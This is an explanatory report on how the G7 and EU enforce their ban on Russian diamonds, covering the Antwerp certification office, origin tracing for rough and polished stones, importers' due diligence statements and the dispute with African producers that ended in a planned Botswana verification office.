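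Under the present rule the certificate must list Botswana, Angola and Russia, so Antwerp will refuse the parcel. An honest dealer takes out the 100 carats of Russian stones, sells them in a market without a ban, and gets a new certificate naming Botswana and Angola for the other 900 carats. Russia still sells its diamonds, though perhaps at a lower price, and the EU no longer buys them.

A dishonest dealer can ask for a certificate that names Botswana and Angola but covers all 1,000 carats. If officials in Dubai grant it, the inspector in Antwerp will find an unbroken seal, the right weight and a plausible value. The inspector might notice that the air waybill does not fit the declared origin, or that the parcel contains stones unusual for the listed countries. An experienced sorter can sometimes recognise a single mine's output by its characteristic mix of sizes, shapes and colours. But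 sorting destroys that pattern, and the dealer has already sorted this parcel.

The dealer could also get a correct certificate for 1,000 carats of Botswanan and Angolan stones, then replace 100 carats of them with Russian stones of similar size and quality before officials seal the container.

The accuracy of the list therefore depends on the government that issues the certificate. The authorities in Dubai can start from the certificate that arrived with the Russian stones. But to connect those stones with a parcel that leaves months later, after several dealers have bought, split and recombined them, officials would need to follow each dealer's stock, which the KP does not require. The United Arab Emirates also does not take part in the ban, so its officials have no sanctions of their own to enforce when they fill in the form.

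The rule is still an improvement. A dealer who wants to hide Russian stones must now get a false statement onto a government document, where previously a vague one was enough. If an investigator later finds records showing that the dealer bought Russian stones, a certificate that omits Russia is evidence of fraud. A certificate that read "mixed origin" would not have been, because it did not rule out Russian stones.

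The rule would be better if the list included quantities. A parcel can be listed as "Botswana, Angola" whether it contains one Angolan stone or a thousand. AWDC's *Ensure Smooth Import through Diamond Office* asks importers to give a percentage for each country on the invoice or packing list, but only "if available". If percentages were compulsory, officials could add up the carats that Dubai's certificates attributed to Angola in a year and compare the total with Angola's shipments to Dubai. If Dubai exported 5 million carats of "Angolan" stones after receiving 4 million, and old stocks could not explain the difference, some of the stones came from elsewhere. KP members already exchange the trade statistics that would show Angola's shipments.

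Russia's finance ministry says the effort has failed, arguing that the G7 has not managed to set up a separate origin check and that Russia's weight in the market makes one unworkable, according to RBC's *Минфин заявил о провале инициативы G7 по сертификации алмазов* (2026). The ministry is an interested party, and the Antwerp office does exist and issue certificates. But the ministry has a stronger case that the check is not separate. AWDC spokesperson Ine Tassignon told Rose that the Kimberley Process was "the backbone" of G7 certification. Although the G7 went outside the KP to ban Russian stones, it still identifies them using KP certificates, which governments outside the coalition fill in.

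### Whether the stone itself reveals its origin

A laboratory test of origin would free the inspectors from this dependence. The Antwerp procedure does not have one, and AWDC's lists of suitable evidence include tracing systems and grading reports but no chemical test of where a stone was mined. Such a test is missing mostly because of how diamonds form.

A diamond is almost pure carbon, so anything that might distinguish a Siberian stone from an Angolan one has to be in its impurities. Gem diamonds contain very little besides carbon and nitrogen. A laboratory can vaporise a speck of the stone with a laser and measure the trace elements in the vapour, but these are often present at only a few parts per billion or less, close to the limit of what the instruments can detect. The method also leaves a tiny pit in the stone.

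Inclusions, small crystals of other minerals inside some diamonds, provide more information. They can show what kind of rock the diamond grew in, at what pressure, and sometimes how long ago. But similar rocks lie beneath the ancient cores of several continents, so a garnet inclusion consistent with a Siberian mine may be equally consistent with a South African one. The most valuable diamonds also tend to lack inclusions, because buyers pay more for stones without them.

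Spectroscopy, which measures how a stone absorbs or emits light, is quick and does no damage. It shows how much nitrogen a diamond contains and how the nitrogen atoms are arranged, which depends on the temperature in the mantle and how long the stone spent there. It is hard to identify a mine this way because stones from one mine can have very different nitrogen contents, and the ranges for different mines overlap.

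Separating diamonds from two known mines is much easier than deciding whether a stone that could come from anywhere in the world is Russian. To decide that, a laboratory needs reference stones from every mine that might have produced it, including river deposits where artisanal diggers work and water has mixed stones from several sources. It would also need samples from Russia's mines, and Alrosa has no reason to provide new ones.

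If a test classified 95 per cent of both Russian and non-Russian stones correctly, and 30 of the 1,000 stones in a shipment were Russian, it would flag about 28 Russian stones and about 48 others. Because most of the flagged stones would not be Russian, no court would convict a dealer on the strength of one such result, even from a test this good.

The same imaginary test would be more useful for judging the shipment as a whole. It should flag about 50 stones in 1,000 in a clean shipment, give or take about 7. In the mixed one it should flag about 77, which a clean shipment would be very unlikely to produce by chance. That would justify an investigation, provided that the 5 per cent error rate held for the mines in the shipment. If one Botswanan mine yielded stones that resembled Russian ones, a clean shipment would look just as suspicious.

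Scanning at the mine avoids most of these difficulties because the system recognises individual stones, so nobody needs to know what Siberian diamonds have in common. The mining company records each stone's shape, surface and internal features soon after extraction. A second scan later shows whether a stone matches a record.

A scan record is only as reliable as its first entry, so a company that bought a Russian stone and scanned it as one it had mined itself would give the stone a clean record. Cutting removes the stone's outer shape, so it needs new scans at each stage to keep the record continuous. A missing record is weak evidence that a stone is Russian, because most artisanal diggers have no scanners. If Antwerp admitted only scanned stones, it would shut out many poor Africans along with Alrosa.

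The EU first planned a more ambitious check than the present one. According to IPIS, it announced at the end of 2023 that all rough diamonds above 0.5 carat would have to be on a blockchain ledger by September 2024, so that buyers could trace them from the mine to the finished jewellery. A blockchain ledger is a shared digital record that is hard to alter afterwards, but it doesn't establish that an entry was true when someone made it.

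### The first months of 2024

The check relies mainly on documents, so the early problems were mainly with paperwork. From 1 March 2024, importers of stones of 1 carat and above had to submit three times as much documentation as before, according to Rose. Many did not know what the office required, and the office seems to have been unsure too.

On 13 March, 146 companies signed a letter of complaint to AWDC. Rapaport News' *Sanctions Causing Shipment Delays in Antwerp, Traders Say* quotes it at length. The traders supported the sanctions in principle. They had been assured that shipments would clear in under 24 hours, but "even straightforward cases" were taking more than a week. The office had held up rough diamonds that came directly from African producers, polished stones from factories there, and goods returning from trade fairs. It had also stopped part of a purchase that one De Beers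 client made from the company in February, and stones below the size threshold, which the new rules did not cover. The companies had raised their concerns months earlier and had heard nothing back.

The letter mentioned a "significant increase in expenses" but gave no figure. A rough calculation suggests that the delay cost far more than the inspection. A dealer who borrows at 8 per cent a year to finance a €1 million parcel pays about €1,500 in interest for each week the stones are held up, nearly four times the office's fee. Losing a customer who needed the stones that week could cost even more. An executive in Antwerp told Rapaport that some shippers were already trying to route their goods around the city.

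A Belgian official replied that the delays were temporary and already easing. Zhdannikov and Payne (2024) reported for Reuters, in *Russian diamond ban creates costly delays, Antwerp diamond dealers say*, that the indirect ban had started as goods were returning from the Hong Kong fair, an annual peak. They also noted that the market was weak, with large stocks and prices about a quarter below their early 2022 peak, so the disruption probably did less harm than it would have in a busy year.

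AWDC responded the next day. Its chief executive, Ari Epstein, said the office would process correct declarations first, rather than in order of arrival, and promised that properly documented goods would clear within 24 hours. The government agreed to hold an information session, and a webinar covered the required papers in detail. By 29 March, Epstein was reporting that complete files consistently took less than a day and that the share of incomplete files had fallen from 90 per cent to less than 15, according to *"Dramatic Decrease" in Antwerp Diamond Delays* (Jeffay, 2024) on the trade site IDEX Online.

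These are the office's own figures, and the 24-hour claim leaves out incomplete files, which were the ones that waited. Even so, the fall from 90 to 15 per cent in a month is good evidence that missing documents caused much of the backlog. Importers had learned what to bring, while the number of inspectors cannot have changed much in that time, and the government was still only planning to hire 30 more when Rose visited in the spring. A list of the required documents in January would probably have prevented much of the delay.

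The protest also led AWDC and De Beers to write an open letter asking the Belgian prime minister, Alexander De Croo, to reconsider sending all diamonds for G7 markets through Antwerp. They pointed out that other G7 members had concentrated on making importers declare the origin of their stones, while the EU had pursued a single node, according to Rapaport News' *De Beers, AWDC Ask Belgium to Reconsider Sanctions Requirements*. AWDC's signature is striking because it runs the office that stood to gain the traffic. Its members evidently feared that dealers would avoid Antwerp altogether if they had a choice.

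In June 2024 the EU exempted old stock and clarified that certified rough diamonds do not need to be verified again when they return. This resolved the problem for some of the goods stuck after the Hong Kong fair. The EU kept Antwerp as its only verification node. On 23 May, AWDC (2024) had asked for at least one additional verification point, outside the G7, mainly to benefit African producers. In November 2024, Botswana and the G7 announced plans for one in Botswana.

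## Proving origin after a diamond has been cut

The Antwerp check covers rough diamonds, but most diamonds Europeans buy arrive already polished, usually from India, where factories can legally cut Russian stones alongside others. An importer of polished stones must show where each one was mined, but cutting destroys most of the evidence.

### What happens in the factory

Packing lists and scans identify a rough stone by its weight and shape, and cutting changes both. *Methods and Challenges of Establishing the Geographic Origin of Diamonds* (Smith, Smit and Shirey, 2022) shows a 404.2-carat rough diamond from the Lulo mine in Angola. The main polished stone cut from it weighed 163.4 carats, about 40 per cent as much. Cutters often get two or more polished stones from one piece of rough, so one entry in a mine's records may correspond to several stones with different owners.

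Diamonds are sorted again after they are cut. Smith and colleagues note that dealers may mix the stones further once they are polished, because buyers then choose mainly by cut, colour, clarity and carat weight. A factory that kept each country's stones apart would have more parcels to manage and less uniform ones to sell. No government document records a polished stone's origin, since Kimberley Process (KP) certificates cover only rough diamonds.

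Suppose a factory in Surat, the centre of India's cutting industry, buys 1,000 carats of Botswanan rough with a G7 certificate and 1,000 carats of Russian rough from Dubai. If cutting removes 55 per cent of the weight, each purchase yields 450 carats of polished stones. The factory's sorters combine them by size and colour, and it sells all 900 carats to European buyers as Botswanan. The certificate and invoices are genuine, so the fraud shows only when the weight sold is compared with the weight certified. At that rate of loss, 1,000 carats of rough cannot yield 900 carats of polished stones, but a buyer who takes 20 carats never sees the total.

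Chemistry helps even less with cut diamonds than with rough ones. JCK's *The Origin of Diamonds Can Be Fingerprinted, Study Shows* describes a method that matched three rough parcels to their sources by their trace elements. The method needs a parcel from a single place, preferably of 50 stones or more, and does not work on individual stones or polished ones.

### A ledger for every stone

In December 2023 the EU planned to close the gap by recording each stone on a shared digital ledger, according to National Jeweler's *Lab-Grown Diamonds, Finished Jewelry to Fall Under G7 Ban, EU Says* (2023). Companies would register each rough diamond as a "digital twin", a data record of that stone, together with a certificate of its origin. The record would follow the stone through cutting and polishing, and the importer would present it at the border. A pilot would begin on 1 March 2024. Companies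 could use any system until the end of August, and the EU's ledger would become compulsory on 1 September.

That left eight and a half months to build the ledger. A Commission spokesperson told National Jeweler that authorities and companies throughout the G7 and the EU were meant to use it. But the G7 leaders had promised a certification system only for rough diamonds. Indian factories would have had to make most of the later entries, and India had not joined the ban.

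In June 2024 the Council moved the traceability deadline to 1 March 2025. In February 2025, with less than a week to go, it postponed it again, to 1 January 2026. The EU said it still had to settle "governance issues associated with the traceability system" with the G7 and other countries, according to National Jeweler's *EU Once Again Pushes Back Deadline on Diamond Traceability* (2025). It also wanted to keep watching whether G7 members were applying comparable rules.

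The Antwerp trade body AWDC welcomed the delay and credited it partly to its own talks with the authorities. In *Antwerp Diamond Industry Welcomes Postponement of Deadline for Mandatory Traceability*, AWDC complained that nobody yet knew how the system would work or who would govern it. Small firms, which make up more than half of Antwerp's 1,470 active diamond companies, had the most difficulty adapting. AWDC also wanted the EU to be free to change its approach if other G7 countries did not do their part.

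Small firms can catch up if they get more time. Uneven rules are a more lasting objection, because a dealer in Antwerp who pays for tracing is at a disadvantage as long as a competitor in New York does not have to. As of February 2025, the United States had not announced a tracing system. Governance was probably a serious objection too, because one of the most developed platforms, Tracr, belonged to De Beers, and other mining companies had reason to hesitate before giving a competitor a record of every stone they produced.

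### From a certificate to a statement

On 17 December 2025, two weeks before the new deadline, the European Commission told importers that the rule would have to change. It blamed "a lack of coherence on the evidence requirements applied internationally" and did not say that the technology had failed. It still recommended evidence from commercial platforms, but importers could use other documents instead. AWDC's spokesperson, Ine Tassignon, told JCK that traders were relieved. She said larger companies were far along with their tracing systems, but some smaller ones had not started.

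From 1 January 2026, the Commission's guidance asked for only a due diligence statement, but the regulation still required traceability evidence and certification. The Commission said it would keep accepting documents until the Council amended the text. In February, AWDC told traders to expect publication on the 23rd, but the amendment was part of the EU's twentieth sanctions package, which Hungary and Slovakia were blocking, as Crowell & Moring's *Deadlock Broken* (2026) records. The package also covered energy, shipping and finance, so diamonds were probably not the reason they blocked it, but the two coalition members still delayed the rule on diamond evidence by two months.

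The Council of the European Union adopted Regulation 2026/506 on 23 April. Since the following day, the law has required "traceability evidence, including a due-diligence statement" for polished diamonds. For the sixteen weeks before that, only guidance required the statement. AWDC's notices still give 1 January as the starting date because traders had to begin attaching the statement then.

The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, presented the change as "stricter due diligence" in *Russian energy revenues, trade, crypto and military industries targeted*. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted that importers would supply statements "instead of certificates". Both descriptions are fair. The new rule is stricter than the old practice, under which, according to Tassignon, importers of polished stones only had to attest that they were not buying Russian diamonds. It is also weaker than the rule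 that the EU had twice postponed.

### What the importer signs

The importer fills in the Commission's one-page template with the company's name, address and customs registration number, the invoice number and the date. An authorised representative signs three assurances: that the polished diamonds were not mined or made "wholly or in part" in Russia, even if they were later transformed elsewhere; that the company took reasonable steps to verify their origin and to keep stones of unknown origin apart from traceable ones; and that its internal controls follow the Commission's guidance. Importers may use other wording. One statement can cover several parcels in a shipment, and the company must keep it for five years.

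The template has no space for the country where the stones were mined. An importer of rough diamonds must present a KP certificate that lists every country where they were mined, whereas an importer of polished diamonds signs only a statement that the stones were not mined in Russia. The regulation separately requires evidence of the country of origin, and AWDC's *Update Sanctions against Russian Diamonds* advises importers to ask their suppliers for it and record the answer. But if the form included the country, officials could compare claims across shipments without opening each company's files.

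AWDC describes the importer's duty as an "effort obligation" and not a "result obligation", a distinction Belgian lawyers use for contracts. A surgeon, for example, normally owes a patient careful treatment but does not guarantee a cure, while a carrier who promises to deliver a crate must deliver it. On AWDC's reading, an importer who made reasonable enquiries has met this duty even if the stone later turns out to be Russian. EU sanctions law similarly protects people who did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were breaking the rules, although the stone would still be banned.

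AWDC represents the importers and calls its plan an interpretation, so a court might read the rules less favourably to importers. The first assurance in the template is an unqualified statement of fact, although elsewhere in its guidance the Commission asks importers to show origin "to the best of their knowledge".

Even so, there is a good argument for a duty of effort. A duty of result would be almost impossible to enforce, because nobody can prove from a polished stone that it is Russian. An inspector can, however, check an importer's files to see whether the importer asked about origin. But a dealer can ask every question, file every answer and still import Russian diamonds.

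### The documents behind the statement

Every shipment needs an invoice or similar document that identifies the buyer and seller and gives the number of parcels, their weight and value, and the route. Importers must produce further evidence of origin only if the authorities ask for it.

AWDC has changed its advice on which evidence counts most. Its *EU Import Guidelines* (2025), a guide for the January start, said that G7 numbers and the "GF" numbers for old stock could serve as strong proof, and treated platform records as complementary. By February 2026, AWDC ranked platform records above G7 numbers, GF numbers and KP certificates for the original rough. The importer must be able to link these numbers and certificates to the polished stones. The new order makes more sense, especially for GF numbers, because Russian stones can also have them if they are old enough.

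Invoices, customs declarations, air waybills and laboratory reports rank below these. They can show whether a supplier's account is consistent, but seldom where a stone was mined. An importer may also rely on the country recorded in its own stock system, which can be a spreadsheet. In that case, AWDC tells the importer to keep the supplier's email confirming that country.

The email is the weak point, because the Surat factory in the example could write one in a minute and has more reason to lie than anyone else in the chain. Even an honest supplier may know only what a Dubai dealer in rough diamonds once wrote to it. AWDC's advice is also unclear about whether the importer needs an answer at all. AWDC first says that the importer must share the supplier's confirmation, then that the importer must show an effort to "request/receive" the information.

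Belgium's economy ministry checks these files at random. In February it did so after customs clearance, when an importer might already have sold the stones, and companies had ten calendar days to reply. Since 4 May the ministry has checked files before clearance, according to AWDC's *UPDATE Spotchecks by the FPS Economy on imports of polished diamonds* (2026). The importer now has ten business days to reply, and the goods stay blocked until the papers arrive. Dealers who borrowed to buy the stones keep paying interest during the wait, so they have good reason to prepare the file in advance.

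### Matching a rough scan to a polished stone

Commercial platforms already track the origin of some stones, as the EU's ledger was supposed to do for all of them. In *From Rough to Polished*, Sarine, an Israeli maker of diamond-scanning equipment, describes its method. The mine uploads a three-dimensional scan of each rough stone with its country of origin, and the cutter scans the stone again on arrival. If the two scans match, the system registers the stone to its new owner; otherwise, it alerts the manufacturer.

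This shows only that the right rough stone has reached the factory. Following it through cutting is harder. Factories already scan rough stones to map their flaws and work out which polished stones would fit inside them. According to Diamond World, Sarine uses data from these planning and quality-control systems to register the stone again when it is partly cut and when it is finished. Each scan must be compatible with the one before, so a finished stone must fit inside the rough it supposedly came from, with any remaining flaws in the right places.

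A small polished stone would fit inside many pieces of rough, so fit alone proves little. The Gemological Institute of America (GIA), which runs grading laboratories, therefore compares dimensions, spectra, video and still images when it matches a polished stone to its rough. GIA says no single feature is conclusive. Very clean stones are presumably harder to match, since they have fewer flaws to compare.

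Tracr's *Rough check* describes the platform's match rates as probabilistic. A match can fail because of a poor scan, a large difference in weight or a change made to the stone before scanning, so a failed match is a reason to look again and not evidence that someone has swapped the stone.

### How much of the supply the platforms cover

Tracr had registered more than five million rough diamonds by May 2026, when GIA (2026) agreed to buy 30 per cent of the company. They represented about two thirds of De Beers' production by value. If De Beers mines roughly 30 per cent of the world's diamonds by value, its registered stones make up about 20 per cent of world output, or nearly 30 per cent of output outside Russia. The share by number must be much lower, because De Beers concentrates on larger stones.

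This bias towards large stones matters little for the EU rule, because Tracr should still include nearly all the new De Beers stones that the rule affects. De Beers registers every newly mined rough stone of 1 carat or more on Tracr, and a polished stone of 0.5 carat, the smallest that needs an EU statement, usually comes from a rough stone of at least 1 carat.

Mountain Province, a Canadian mining company, joined Tracr in 2024, and Botswana's state-owned trader, the Okavango Diamond Company, followed in 2025. Okavango began with stones of 0.75 to 1.5 carats and of 2 to 10 carats, according to Rapaport's *Okavango Diamond Company Expands Traceability with Tracr Integration*. Tracr had more than 40 participants in 2025.

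These figures are for rough stones. If a factory outside the platform buys one, the record stops there, so the share of polished stones with a complete record is smaller, perhaps much smaller. Tracr's chief executive, Jillian Wolk, told National Jeweler that she would work to "drive downstream adoption" (*GIA's Tracr Investment Is First Step Toward Industry-Owned Platform*, 2026). Since April 2026, owners of registered stones have been able to get the Tracr record with a GIA grading report, which should make the record more useful to jewellers. De Beers still owns 70 per cent of Tracr, although it says it wants the wider industry to own it eventually.

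A Swiss company, Provenance Proof, marks stones instead of matching scans. IDEX Online's *Swiss Lab Expands Spray-On DNA Tech to Diamonds* reports that the company applies particles of synthetic DNA that encode the mine, the period of mining and the country of manufacture, which a laboratory can read later. The company has begun with melee (small polished diamonds), which is too small to need an EU statement. If the company marks a stone only after polishing, it still has to rely on someone else's account of the stone's earlier history.

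### Three levels of proof

| Level of proof | Cost | What it misses | How a false claim comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare declaration | A few minutes for each shipment | Lies, and errors that suppliers pass on in good faith | A tip-off, a leak or an investigation of the supplier |
| Declaration with documents | Staff time and five years of records; delays if officials block the goods | Genuine papers attached to the wrong stones; false emails from suppliers | A spot check, or papers that contradict each other |
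| Stone-by-stone tracing | Scanners, software and separate handling; highest per carat for small stones | A false first entry at the mine; swaps that the matching fails to detect | A scan that does not match, although the factory may be the first to know |

The diamond trade has long used declarations without requiring proof. Since 2002 sellers have been able to print a warranty on their invoices under a voluntary World Diamond Council scheme. The council created the scheme to extend the KP's safeguards against conflict diamonds to polished stones and jewellery, but Alrosa's diamonds pass the KP's test. IDEX Online's *New World Diamond Council Warranty Rules Take Effect* reports that a revised version took full effect in September 2026 and adds a due diligence process covering human rights, labour rights, corruption and money laundering. A declaration costs almost nothing, but it does not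 help prosecutors discover that a seller has lied. It only gives them a false statement to cite if they find out some other way.

If the factory in Surat has to supply documents, it can still disguise the origin of its diamonds by sending every buyer the same G7 number, a real invoice and an email that names Botswana. To catch it, officials would have to add up all the polished stones sold under that number and notice that 1,000 carats of rough had yielded an implausible 900 carats of polished stones. They cannot do this at present, because they see the supporting papers only for the shipments they check.

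Random checks are more likely to catch regular offenders than people who cheat once. Suppose officials checked one shipment in twenty and detected half the false files they opened, which may be optimistic. Someone who brought in a single false shipment would have a 2.5 per cent chance of being caught, while a dealer who brought in twenty a year would have about a 40 per cent chance of being caught that year.

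Tracing would make the same fraud much harder. A scanned rough stone can account for only the few polished stones that fit inside it, whereas any number of buyers can quote the same certificate number. Once the factory had used up its Botswanan records, it would have none left for the Russian stones. It would have to pass off a Russian stone as cut from a particular registered rough diamond, or find a mining company willing to register Russian rough as its own.

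But the EU does not require tracing, so the factory can leave its Russian stones off the platform and send an email instead. As long as officials accept the email, voluntary tracing helps honest sellers prove where their stones came from but does not stop dishonest ones. The EU could start by requiring tracing only for polished stones of, say, 2 carats and above, where a scan costs little compared with the stone's price and the mining companies' coverage is best. It would first have to decide what to do about diggers who have no scanner.

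## Settling with the African producers

Most of the stones that go through the G7's origin check are not Russian. A dealer who sends Botswanan rough to Antwerp has to show that it did not come from Russia. Under the plans of late 2023, a stone cut in Surat and sold in Paris would also have needed a record that began with a G7 certificate. Only Antwerp issued those certificates, so any rough diamond that might eventually be sold in a G7 country would have had to pass through Belgium first. Rose puts the G7's share of consumer demand for diamonds at roughly 70 per cent.

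Angola, Botswana and Namibia together produce 30 per cent of the world's diamonds, according to Reuters' *US lukewarm on G7 Russian diamond ban after industry backlash* (2024). They objected before Antwerp issued its first certificate.

### The presidents' letter

At the Kimberley Process (KP) plenary in November 2023, African governments complained that nobody had included them in the planning. G7 representatives first replied that the scheme was purely about Russia and did not concern African governments. IPIS thinks the G7 underestimated how a certification scheme for the whole trade would affect producers. The G7 leaders promised consultations in their statement of 6 December.

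In February 2024 the eight G7 and EU envoys in Botswana published a joint article, which appeared in Future Media News' *New Natural Diamond Prosperity for Botswana* (2024). They thanked the government for inviting the G7's technical team and hoped that "streamlined access" to G7 markets would bring more diamond jobs to the country. They acknowledged that Botswana had not itself banned Russian diamonds.

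That same month the presidents of the three countries wrote to the G7 leaders. They argued that a fixed entry point would be unfair, restrict their freedom and reduce their revenues. Botswana's president, Mokgweetsi Masisi, told diplomats in Gaborone on 3 April that his country had drafted the letter and the other two had signed it after minor changes. He had not yet received a reply.

Masisi argued that the detour through Antwerp would raise costs, slow deliveries and undo years of work to keep more of the diamond business at home, according to *Masisi appeals for international support against G7 move* (2024) in the government's Daily News. Producers would also lose the freedom to choose where they exported. In remarks quoted in VOA's *Botswana leads calls on G7 countries to review diamond tracking initiative* (2024), he said Botswana knew where it had mined its diamonds and called it "impudence"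 to make Antwerp the only place to verify this. His minerals minister, Lefoko Moagi, called the routing "a logistical nightmare", according to Jeffay's *G7 Sanctions are Lose-Lose, say African Producers* (2024).

Masisi said the G7 had not consulted producers, but he also said it had sent people to Botswana who were patronising and "had essentially made up their minds". So his complaint was that the G7 consulted producers only after deciding. Jaff Bamenjo of the KP's Civil Society Coalition thought both sides had legitimate interests, but agreed that the G7 should have involved the producers from the start.

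Masisi overstated the rule then in force. He said it covered all rough and polished diamonds bound for G7 countries, but only rough diamonds entering the EU had to go through Antwerp. American importers could certify their own stones. His argument fits the tracing plan for September 2024 much better, and that plan was still official policy when he spoke.

### What the detour would have cost

The direct costs look bearable. If the three countries' share of output is about the same by value, it was worth about $2.8 billion in 2025, based on KP figures. The Diamond Office's standard fee of 0.04 per cent would come to about $1.1 million. AWDC, the Antwerp trade body, says it adds no charge for the G7 certificate. If dealers borrow at 8 per cent, each week of delay would cost $4.3 million in interest. The fee and a week's delay together come to about 0.2 per cent of the stones' value. Secure freight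 and insurance would add to this, but stones under 0.5 carat would not have to make the trip. Hans Merket of IPIS told VOA in April 2024 that he thought the added costs were manageable.

Botswana, however, is unusually exposed to a fall in diamond income, while Angola also has oil income. Diamonds typically bring in about a third of Botswana's national revenue, according to Reuters' *Botswana seeing soft recovery in diamond demand, mines minister says* (2026), so a 3 per cent fall in diamond income would cut national revenue by about 1 per cent.

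The bigger worry was where people would sort and trade the stones. *Untapped Diamond Value Addition Opportunities Linger* (allAfrica, 2026) reports figures that Serty Leburu gave a mining conference in June 2026. Leburu runs DTC Botswana, which sorts and values most of the country's rough diamonds. She said exploration and mining were worth about $14 billion worldwide, compared with $18 billion for sorting, valuing and sales, $34 billion for cutting and polishing, and $75 billion for jewellery. The KP valued the world's 2025 output at only $9.2 billion, so her numbers probably describe better years. But they show that a country that only mines gets the smallest share, which is why the location of sorting and trading mattered politically.

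Botswana had spent decades trying to move beyond mining into later stages of the diamond trade. In 2013 it got De Beers, its partner in the country's main mines, to move its rough diamond sales from London to Gaborone. A compulsory stop in Antwerp would not have reversed this by itself, but it would have given buyers a reason to view and bid on the stones there, since the stones would have had to pass through the city.

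### The case for a single office

Belgium and the EU had good reasons for wanting one office. Other G7 members accept a G7 certificate as evidence of origin, so a mistake by the weakest office would let Russian stones into all of their markets. Dealers with something to hide would look for the most lenient office, and governments competing for the trade might be slow to tighten their checks. A single office provides one standard, one registry and clear responsibility for mistakes. Antwerp was also the only large rough diamond market inside the coalition.

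The G7 also couldn't rely on existing KP certificates. Masisi said the KP had for years given G7 customers certainty about where their diamonds came from, but most of the world's traded rough diamonds had mixed-origin certificates. According to IPIS, the KP also requires governments to do very little to trace stones within their borders or stop smuggling.

Belgian Prime Minister Alexander De Croo told Reuters in March 2024 that he was open to hubs besides Antwerp if they matched its standards. According to Reuters' sources, the G7 had agreed to start with Antwerp and add others later.

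This case is much stronger against Dubai than against Botswana. Officials in Dubai certify stones that several dealers have already mixed, while a parcel that comes straight from a Botswanan mine has not been through dealers. When that parcel reaches Antwerp, the experts there still rely mainly on Botswana's certificate for its origin. The stop in Antwerp has some value because it adds a second inspection by people who do not work for the exporting government, but it adds no independent knowledge of where the stones came from.

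### De Beers and certification at source

De Beers supported the ban but opposed the single office. Its chief executive, Al Cook, asked the G7 leaders in an open letter to involve the producing countries and India, according to Diamond World's *Al Cook of De Beers writes open letter to G7 leaders*. The company told Reuters that producing countries should certify origin at the source, because the further a parcel travels from the mine, the more chances there are for Russian stones to be mixed in.

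De Beers had an obvious interest in certification at source, since it mines most of its diamonds in Botswana and sells them there too. The reasoning is still sound, but limited, because a certificate issued at the mine only describes what left the mine. If a dealer in Dubai later mixes the parcel with other stones, someone still has to check what arrives in Europe, unless the stones travel sealed or have individual scans. Certification at source works best for direct shipments, so checks on arrival matter most for the rest.

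A parcel's "source" can also be more than one country, because De Beers brings rough diamonds from its mines in other countries to Gaborone and sorts them together with Botswana's. For a time, Antwerp made an exception for this mix. AWDC's list of accepted documents includes a mixed-origin certificate for the "De Beers Botswana Sort" alongside single-origin certificates, while other mixed parcels needed further proof. The exception made sense because De Beers has no mines in Russia. Since March 2025, mining companies that combine their own production have also had to name every country of origin on the certificate.

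### Large mines and small diggers

Botswana's output comes from a few large industrial mines, and most of Namibia's comes from ships that dredge the seabed. The companies weigh and record the stones soon after recovery, so officials can compare exports with production. If Botswana exported more carats than it mined, after allowing for stocks and stones imported for sorting, the excess would need an explanation.

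Officials cannot make that comparison in much of Sierra Leone, the Democratic Republic of Congo or the Central African Republic. A digger there may find a stone in a riverbed and sell it the same day to a local buyer, who sells it to an exporter in the capital. Often the first official to see the stone is the one who values it for export. That official has only the exporter's word for where it came from, and it could easily have been carried across a border. A smuggler could also pass off a Russian stone as a digger's find, because nobody has a good figure for how many stones the diggers found.

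Angola has large mines and many small-scale diggers. Alrosa was for decades a major shareholder in Catoca, the country's largest mine, which would make it harder for the G7 to trust an Angolan certificate.

The 0.5-carat threshold helps the diggers, since many of their stones are smaller than that, but the larger stones pay for the months when they find nothing. IPIS warns that traders may stop buying from countries where a stone's origin is difficult to prove, even if the law allows the purchase. This is likely, because a buyer who can get documented stones from Botswana has little reason to take the extra risk.

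*Diamond producers warn of pitfalls in G7's Russia gem ban* reports that in February 2024 industry leaders asked the G7 to give small-scale miners free access to whatever tracing technology it chose. They also wanted these miners to be able to send their rough diamonds to any cutting centre. Free technology would help only if someone registered each stone close to where the miner found it. That means paying staff in hundreds of remote places, because an office in Gaborone would be too far away to register stones for a miner in Sierra Leone.

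### The agreement with Botswana

By the autumn of 2024, several people who had defended or run the single-office system had left or were leaving their posts. Ari Epstein had left AWDC, and his successor, Karen Rentmeesters, publicly supported more offices. De Croo had announced his resignation after losing the June election. National Jeweler's *G7 Announces Botswana as Second Verification 'Node' for Rough Diamonds* (2024) reports both changes and says nearly all of the industry opposed a single checkpoint. Diamond World's *Antwerp Urges Adjustments to G7 Diamond Sanctions* reports that Rentmeesters had suggested putting another office in Botswana because De Beers already sorted its production there.

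Malunga's *Ethical Appeal Key To Botswana Earning Verification Node* reports that Botswana's new president, Duma Boko, came to a diamond conference in Antwerp that November with a delegation that wanted a full exemption from the G7's certification rules. The delegation got a certification office instead. The office keeps the check on Botswanan stones but moves it to Gaborone. The G7 could concede this more easily than an exemption because it left the rule intact for everyone else.

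The terms are in the UK government's *Joint statement on G7 diamond sanctions* (2024), published on 27 November. Belgian and Botswanan teams had compared Botswana's existing controls on rough exports with the G7's requirements in a "gap analysis". The two sides were drafting a roadmap to close the gaps and aimed to have an "export certification node" fully working as soon as possible in 2025.

They did not publish the gaps. To match Antwerp, Botswana would need at least accredited experts who open the parcels and a registry that G7 customs services can consult. Because De Beers brings in stones for sorting, Botswana would also need to keep imported rough apart from its own, or at least account for it. The Antwerp office certifies stones when they arrive, but Botswana's would certify them before export, so importing countries would have to accept inspections they had not carried out.

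News reports presented the matter as almost settled. Reuters' *Botswana to become certifier in G7 Russian diamond ban* (2024) said the agreement looked set to salvage the ban. Merket more cautiously called Botswana "something of a test case" in VOA's *Botswana joins Belgium as center for diamond certification*.

### Whether the Botswana office has opened

Two years later, the office does not appear to be issuing certificates. The European Commission's guidance of 17 December 2025 lists only the Diamond Office in Antwerp as an authority that verifies diamonds. According to AWDC's answers for traders, updated in the following weeks, importers can still get the G7 certificate only through the Diamond Office. The answers also call African verification points a "top priority" for the EU and its partners, which suggests that none is working yet. The UK government's guidance, updated on 12 June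 2026, mentions only Antwerp's certificates among its examples of evidence, though it adds that the list is not exhaustive.

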